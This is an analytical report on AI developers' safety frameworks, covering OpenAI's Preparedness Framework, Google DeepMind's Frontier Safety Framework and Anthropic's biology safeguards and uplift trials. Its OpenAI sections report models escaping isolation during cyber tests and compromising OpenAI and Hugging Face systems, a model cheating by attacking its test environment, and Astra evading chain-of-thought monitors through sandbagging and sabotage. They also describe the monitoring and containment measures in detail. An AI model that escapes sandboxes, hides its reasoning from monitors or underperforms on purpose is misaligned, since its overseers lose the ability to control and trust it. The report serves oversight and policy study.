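| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

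Before OpenAI deploys a model at High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also needs stronger security controls while developing the model. For self-improvement, High requires only the security controls. At Critical, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Version 2 doesn't specify them. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

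*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that "sufficiently minimize" would be the right standard at any level of danger, so it does not indicate how much assurance is enough. The critique also finds OpenAI's level of security impossible to judge from the framework's principles. These include layered defences, limited access rights and regular outside audits, but unlike RAND's security levels, they do not specify which attackers OpenAI must be able to stop. However, the critique credits OpenAI with covering the risk of misalignment when staff use a model internally, which the first version covered in one sentence.

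### Who judges a model

OpenAI applies the framework to every frontier model it plans to release, to internal agents that go substantially beyond existing ones, and to major changes such as releasing a model's weights. Before deployment, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and treat the result as a lower bound on what users might eventually get the model to do. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials or expert red teaming.

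A Safeguards Report describes the ways a model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot extract dangerous help, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model cannot cause the harm on its own, that it would not do so because of its values or because it follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks access to the means. The report is much like a safety case, but OpenAI does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

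The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff from across the company, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

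### The competitor clause

OpenAI allows itself to loosen its requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. In that case, it writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
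- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

This is an argument from marginal risk, and it is much stronger when a rival has released a model than when it has only developed one, because outsiders can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, mentions only the case where a rival releases a model.

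The last condition requires very little, since a company can be more protective than a reckless rival and still be reckless. The first condition is the important one, and OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met. METR's 2023 exception was stricter because it applied only as a last resort.

The public acknowledgement is the best part of the clause, but OpenAI may not always need to make one. The Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore lower the standard in an ordinary review, without OpenAI invoking the clause or telling anyone. In its posts announcing Astra, OpenAI said that the safeguards were sufficient and did not cite a competitor.

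### Cybersecurity, from High to Critical

Cybersecurity is the clearest test of the framework so far. OpenAI and Anthropic differ here, since Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models in capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 76 percent in November. Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI* that in December the company was planning as though new models could reach High.

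OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards the company used from then on, which combined refusal training, classifiers, and systems for finding and disrupting misuse afterwards. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read a model's internal activity and improved its defences against universal jailbreaks.

High also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasoned that a model good at hacking might get past the company's own sandboxes (isolated environments for running models) and monitoring, making every other risk harder to control. Something similar happened in July 2026, when models with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company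 that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the breach. The main gap was probably in where the rules applied, because Version 2 concentrates on deployment, including internal deployment, and a test run below the Critical level does not clearly count as deployment of either kind.

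Astra was not involved in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical. After more testing, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. On one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

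In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These results are impressive, but the threshold refers to flaws of every severity in many critical systems, so it remains uncertain whether Astra meets it. OpenAI seems to have resolved that doubt in favour of caution.

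### The safeguards for Astra

OpenAI used all three arguments about misuse in its case for releasing Astra. It trained the model to refuse more reliably, and in tests with cyber jailbreaks Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky and monitored them over a longer context. Finally, it opened the most advanced cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

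The case against misalignment relied on alignment training and monitoring. One test, based on the Hugging Face breach, gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that passing such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

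The monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and can stop unauthorised activity. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Two of the framework's Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, cover these abilities, so OpenAI needed an argument that held up in spite of them. It argued that alignment is the main protection, and that Astra violates restrictions less often than Sol. This argument relies heavily on the alignment tests, and OpenAI lists the model's awareness of being tested among their limitations.

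### The pauses of 2026

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It gradually resumed this work under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

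The company also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

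OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the breach and the finding about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development, and that OpenAI voluntarily informed the White House. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, calls the slowdown a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. A leading developer slowed down because it could not rule out a danger, which nobody had tried when Anthropic dropped its promise. The delay lasted weeks, however, and a much longer pause would be a harder test.

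However, from 7 August OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. The framework requires a halt once a model reaches Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, so it can argue that it never had to stop completely. This fits the wording, but it also lets a company keep working while its finding is provisional, which gives it a reason to delay a firm finding. Williams and Freund said much the same of Anthropic's old policy.

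In August OpenAI described new network controls, designed so that a single compromised system would not be enough to reach the internet. But it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. Either the controls were not yet in place everywhere or they were not good enough.

### Safety cases and stages of release

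OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a safety case an "aspirational north star" because AI abilities change in ways that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Extending safety cases to training is a change, since a Safeguards Report normally concerns a particular deployment.

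OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, a Japanese outlet, 2026) adds that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Before and during use by staff, OpenAI focuses on testing alignment and monitoring behaviour. At public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

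These rules address the weakness that the July breach exposed, because they apply before deployment. They are not yet part of the Preparedness Framework. On 18 August OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring the new safeguards together, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its safety-case practices. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. Version 2 therefore still contains no standard for Critical models, three months after OpenAI released a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before that release.

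### Whether the framework guarantees anything

The most sceptical reading of version 2 comes from an academic paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). It analyses the framework using affordance theory, which studies the actions that an object makes possible or likely. The paper classifies each provision by whether it demands, requests, encourages, discourages, allows or refuses an action. In this scheme, people can work around everything except a demand or a refusal.

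They found that the framework requires no safety measures. Of the 24 types of AI risk in the catalogue they used, it requests some testing for three and some research for three more. They also found that it encourages OpenAI to deploy models with "medium" capabilities for severe harm and allows the chief executive to deploy more dangerous ones. They identified only one action that the framework rules out, and they concluded that this restriction works against safety because it prevents the Safety Advisory Group from blocking a decision by the chief executive.

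Part of this result follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues note that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", but the same is true of every company policy, so this test can't distinguish a strong voluntary commitment from a weak one. The narrow coverage is mostly deliberate. Many of the 24 types of risk, such as unequal performance across groups, are not catastrophic, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tests for bias and false statements elsewhere. The claim about medium capabilities is overstated. OpenAI removed the labels "low" and "medium" because they had not affected its decisions. Removing them permits the release of models with such capabilities but hardly encourages it.

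The paper also says that the chief executive, Sam Altman, co-leads the board committee that oversees these decisions, but he left it in September 2024. The paper relies on the announcement that created the committee earlier that year. Its main criticism of the governance is still sound, because the chief executive appoints the advisers and can overrule or bypass them, and only the board can intervene.

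The events of 2026 show that a document without guarantees can still influence a company. OpenAI had a public threshold, admitted that it could not rule out having reached it, and delayed a valuable product. But OpenAI itself decided when Astra had reached Critical, how much work to pause and when the safeguards were sufficient, which is the kind of discretion the paper warned about. The law may now add some outside pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to its duties in California and the European Union.

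## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's framework also has two tiers of threshold, but its critical capability levels are closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to OpenAI's Critical threshold, because they mark the point at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, published as Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026, added a lower tier of tracked capability levels. It appears to have still been the latest version in early December.

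### Critical and tracked levels

Google sets a critical level by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. Tracked levels cover risks that appear earlier and would cause significant but not severe harm. Google says it will apply proportionate safeguards and reviews to these.

| Domain | Critical level | Tracked level | Recommended security |
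|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps the same people enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant harm | 2+ |
| Cyber | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, systematically and substantially, with severe harm a reasonable result | None | 2+ |
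| Machine-learning research and misalignment | Acceleration: people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Automation: it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | Has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that, without more safeguards, Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control | 3 for acceleration, 4 for automation |

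Google gives no figure for "severe" or "significant" harm, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers. The framework also leaves out the reference scenarios that testers use to judge how much a model helps with weapons. So when Google reports that a model is below a critical level, outsiders can't tell how much harm the model would have to make possible to reach that level.

Google is clearer about the baseline, measuring a model's help with misuse against a world without generative AI. If it used the previous year's chatbots instead, each new model might add too little to reach the critical capability level.

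### Early-warning tests

Google carries out a full capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The assessment relies mainly on early-warning evaluations, which test the abilities needed in particular threat scenarios. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to show when a model might reach that level before the next assessment. Testers try to give the model the supporting software and computing power that real users would probably have.

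To assess research automation, Google also uses its own rate of progress as evidence. An attacker might work harder than Google's testers to get weapons advice out of a model, but no outsider is likely to work harder than Google at speeding up AI research. This is a good argument, but outsiders cannot reproduce the internal evidence it relies on.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The previous version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), allowed the plan for a model still far from that level to include extra testing. Version 3.1 allows it to include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original threshold was too low, but the framework does not require Google to tell anyone about the change.

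Version 3.1 also loosens the rule on retesting. Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment when a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material improvement in performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk. Staff therefore have to guess what an assessment would find before deciding whether to do one, though they may run lighter tests first.

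The framework sets no comparable deadline for a first assessment before internal use. This omission could matter a lot because OpenAI's July 2026 breach happened during internal tests.

### Separate plans for deployment and security

Google tests its deployment safeguards and writes a residual risk assessment, which must include a safety case if the model has reached a critical level. The "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before release. Google may then revise the assessment in light of incidents.

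For misuse, this process applies only to external deployment. Google can consider the size of the release, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and whether rival models offer the same capability with weaker safeguards. The framework does not list this last factor, called marginal risk, for machine-learning research and misalignment. In that domain, the process also covers high-risk internal deployments, such as using a model to automate AI research or build Google's own security systems.

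Google's security levels follow the goals of RAND's scale, but not its specific measures. Google added level 2+, which builds on RAND's level 2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, using measures such as background checks, isolated environments for untrusted inputs and round-the-clock incident response. Version 3.0 recommended plain level 2 for all misuse domains.

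Google acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends only security level 2+, because it thinks stronger security would hold back innovation too much and expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the damage from a theft. That expectation seems optimistic, since a thief could use the model immediately while defenders would need time to find and fix their weaknesses.

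Only the security condition applies to further development, so it is the only one that could require Google to stop training a model. Google can meet it in three ways:

- by reaching the recommended security level;
- by judging that its existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models;
- by judging that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

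*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, says that Google's response to inadequate safeguards might include pausing deployment or development. Neither version 3.0 nor version 3.1 of the framework mentions a pause.

### Security as an industry-wide measure

Google describes its security levels as the minimum for the whole field and says they would be "of limited social utility" if other frontier developers did not apply them. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends security level 4 but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it.

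The argument is strongest when several companies have similar models. A thief needs only one copy and will probably steal it from the company with the weakest security, so expensive protection at Google would achieve little if a rival's weights were easy to steal. Anthropic made much the same argument for version 3 of its policy.

The argument is much weaker for the first company to reach a level, because no rival has a comparable model to steal. Google says its security is meant to prevent a model from copying its own weights out of the company. The argument also doesn't apply well to that danger, because better security at another developer would not stop a Gemini model from escaping.

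The security levels work more like recommendations than promises, because Google can fall short of them if its security matches its competitors'. Competitors could use the same reasoning about Google, which would leave everyone with weak protection. Google's clause is weaker than OpenAI's competitor clause because Google only has to match its rivals, and the framework does not require it to announce that it has relied on the comparison.

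### How misalignment joined machine-learning research

Version 3.0 covered misalignment in its own section, which Google called exploratory and "illustrative only". The section described two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out steps towards a goal. At the first level, a model had enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google could not rule out that it would undermine human control without additional safeguards. At the second, Google could not rule this out even if it monitored the model's written reasoning and other outputs. Google suggested automated monitoring for the first level and was still researching responses to the second. Neither level affected whether Google could accept a model's risk.

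Version 3.1 combines misalignment with machine-learning research. Google explains that misalignment risks may begin at the stealth level and become severe once models can accelerate or automate AI research. This is reasonable because a model that does AI research may have the skill and access to interfere with its own oversight or with the training of later models.

The merger also attaches requirements to the first misalignment level. When a model reaches it, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including from high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. Google can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies, so alignment tests can take the place of safeguards.

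However, Google moved this level from the critical tier to the tracked tier while barely changing its description. Google doesn't require a safety case for a model that reaches it or recommend a particular security level. A model that might significantly undermine human control doesn't obviously belong in a tier for harms that are less than severe.

The framework no longer includes the second level, so a model that could evade monitoring would reach a critical level only if it also met one of the research thresholds. OpenAI's tests of Astra suggest that this ability already exists.

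### From version 1.0 to version 3.1

Google DeepMind lists four versions, all published within two years.

| Version | Date | Risks covered | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine-learning research | Seven critical levels; early-warning tests with a safety buffer |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; machine-learning research; exploratory work on deceptive alignment | Recommended security levels; review of safety cases before deployment |
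| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Harmful manipulation added; misalignment still exploratory | Sharper definitions; safety cases for large internal deployments of models at the research levels |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Machine-learning research and misalignment combined | Tracked levels; security level 2+; a description of governance; a glossary |

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* offered what it called a spectrum of mitigation options. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*, a post by an early critic, pointed out that the document was just six pages long. That version did call for tests to leave a buffer of at least six times the effective compute, so that a model would not pass a critical level between assessments. The current version, 3.1, gives no such number and lets Google decide what buffer is adequate.

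Some later changes made the framework firmer. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened the critical levels in version 3.0 to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1 removes the words "for example" before the conditions for accepting a model's risk. But it also drops the word "reliably" from version 3.0's statement that the review process would "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk. Google also used to promise to update the framework at least once a year and now promises only to review it.

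### Who approves a safety case

In the new three-sentence section on governance, Google describes its internal structure as well established and comprehensive, and says responsibilities are clearly defined at all levels, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns. The section doesn't name the committee or executive who approves a safety case, and the rest of the framework refers only to the "appropriate governance function".

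The framework is weakest on governance. Anthropic and OpenAI also leave a lot of power with management, but outsiders know who is responsible. Outsiders cannot tell from Google's framework whether the people who approve a safety case are independent of the team that wants to release the model, or whether the board hears about disagreements.

Google also decides internally most of the other important questions, such as whether a model has reached a level and whether its safeguards are adequate. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis and that it balances safety with innovation. Relying on judgement is probably unavoidable while the science is immature, but it makes independent checks more important. The framework says only that Google may involve outside experts and governments where appropriate. If a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material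 risk to overall public safety", Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities.

### The levels applied to Gemini

Google's published reports go further than the framework requires. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), on the risks covered by version 3.0 of the framework. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry in an archive of company policies, records that the later Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level. The alert threshold worked as intended, warning Google while the model was still below the critical level.

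Google launched Gemini 4 Argon more cautiously, withholding it from the general public on 30 September 2026 (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first users were vetted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide (Kovacs, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, 2026). Because the defenders had access without the usual guardrails, safety depended heavily on choosing them well.

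The framework allows this kind of limited release. Google can even skip the full capability assessment for a release to a small group of trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. General release followed on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical levels in all four domains and against both tracked levels. It also covers independent external testing in each of the three misuse domains. In the part on weapons, it considers whether the model recognised it was being tested or deliberately underperformed.

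Google's clearest published conclusions are about AI research. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. If these findings are right, Argon had reached neither of the two research levels, since one requires a substantial acceleration of AI progress and the other requires full automation of a team's work. Google is well placed to know this, but readers have to rely on what it reports about its own productivity.

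The report also has a broader assessment of loss of control, with a section on the assumptions behind it. That section is useful because critics can challenge an assumption even when they can't repeat the tests. The alignment assessment that follows covers whether the model cheats, exploits loopholes in its instructions or oversteps them.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders could more easily check the commitments on public reporting that Google had made at the Seoul summit. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, but published its model card, a short document on a model's limitations and safety, only about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. Google replied that it was meeting them and that the model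 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

The dates support the complaint that the public received safety information late, but they don't show that Google failed to test the model before releasing it. The Seoul text set no deadline for publication, so whether Google broke its promise depends on how soon a company must report after people start using a model.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said that the next detailed technical report would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Under that schedule, Google could let the public use a model labelled a preview without having to publish a detailed report on it. A promise to publish by the first day of public access, whatever the company called the release, would have prevented this and been easy for outsiders to check.

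The wait was much shorter for Argon. Google dated the safety report October 2026, the month of the model's general release, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the safety approach on the day of that release. By then, the first vetted defenders had had access for almost two weeks.

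## The biological weapons threshold, from test to safeguard to lapse

Developers have the most experience applying the threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic now calls this threshold CB-1, and it concerns significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic first applied the safeguards for this threshold to a model in May 2025. In August 2026, it disclosed that an important part of those safeguards had not covered about 50,000 people for eleven months.

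### How testers measure uplift

Knowledge tests are the easiest evidence to gather. The best models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that such scores may overstate how much a model would help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

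In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model on realistic problems and judge whether its help would matter. They can spot a plan that reads well but would never work, a flaw that can't be detected with an answer key. The result is still an opinion, and it depends on which specialists the developer chooses.

Controlled trials come closest to measuring uplift directly. Until 2026, most public trials measured only how well people could find information or write a plan. The few that included laboratory work either were very short or had at most ten participants.

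Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report relies mainly on realistic tasks, uplift trials, comparisons with expert performance and experts' impressions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees with that choice and finds formal knowledge tests less informative. But none of these methods shows how much help is "significant", and Anthropic's threshold gives no figure. A relative increase is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since tripling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves it tiny. Mowshowitz worries more about a tenfold speed-up than a moderate one, and most about a model that lets people do things they otherwise couldn't.

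A company that waits for proof therefore leaves people using the model without safeguards while it waits. If it adds safeguards too early, it spends money and annoys some legitimate users, but it can loosen them later. Adding them too late could allow a mass-casualty attack. This is a good reason to act on suspicion, provided that the expense and inconvenience of the safeguards are small compared with the potential harm.

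### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had ruled out a need for ASL-3 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but warned that models in the near future might require it. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, stayed at the ASL-2 standard.

One piece of evidence was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The difference was too large to dismiss, although someone with a better written plan would still be far from having a weapon.

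Anthropic's policy at the time required the safeguards whenever the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic called its decision to apply them proactive, which makes it sound more voluntary than it was, and said that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. It could remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

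OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The safeguards included a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a second model that reasoned about whether the answer was acceptable.

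Both companies could be cautious and still release their models by adding extra filters, which probably made it easier to act on weak evidence. Their decisions show that a threshold can prompt a company to build safeguards, but we can infer little from them about whether a company would accept a long delay on the same evidence.

### The layers of safeguard

Anthropic had published a plan for its deployment safeguards in October 2024. It had four layers, each intended to catch what the one before it missed.

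1. Access controls match the safeguards to the user. The public gets the standard protections. A partner who needs looser ones goes through a check of its trustworthiness and of the benefits of its work.
2. Real-time classifiers read each request and each answer. They update their score as the model writes, so they can stop an answer partway through.
3. Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
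4. Rapid response deals with jailbreaks that have already worked. Staff retrain the classifiers on the new technique, or change the model's instructions if they cannot fix the problem at once.

The version that Anthropic activated for Opus 4 aimed only to stop the model from guiding someone through a whole weapons project in a way that added to what people could do without language models. Anthropic was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks. It did not try to block isolated facts that anyone can look up, or jailbreaks that work only on particular questions.

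Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an updated version of the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals in ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took about 24 percent more computing power. Those are good results for a filter, but a determined attacker can keep trying, so the later layers matter.

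Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are large, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and would be more likely to set off an alarm. The limit was still preliminary in May 2025.

The deployment safeguards became much more intrusive with Claude Fable 5. When they trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that this happens in under 5 percent of sessions across all topics, and acknowledges that the safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. Mowshowitz calls the biology classifiers draconian. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the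 biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false positives, but kept blocking dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work.

Researchers who need more can apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a verification programme for organisations in the life sciences. Access control, the first layer, is much more important here because a vetted user can get help that the classifiers deny to everyone else.

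Anthropic tests the classifiers by attacking them. Its automated red-teaming system did better than the participants in its bug bounties in almost every comparison it reported in October 2026. Those participants may not be the right comparison, because a system can outperform them and still miss what a well-resourced attacker would find. Mowshowitz concludes from the August Risk Report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other methods do.

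### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with hands-on biology. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no training beyond safety.

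Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The control group of 76 had internet access with all language models blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the Opus 4 series, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from.

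The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with the models did (5.2 percent), and five without them did (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models either greatly hindering or greatly helping participants.

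Other measures were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

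Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to the models lost some confidence in them, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. The models explained step-by-step procedures well but often made mistakes on a task that required precise technical details, and novices were not well equipped to catch those mistakes.

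The trial's biggest weakness is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without the models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that raising that chance to 90 percent would take more than 400 people in each group, over five times as many as took part.

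The tasks also left out much of a real project, including obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one continuous piece of work. These omissions could hide barriers that a model cannot remove, or barriers that it would help a lot with. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because people are getting better at using models and the models are improving. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body set up by AI developers, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

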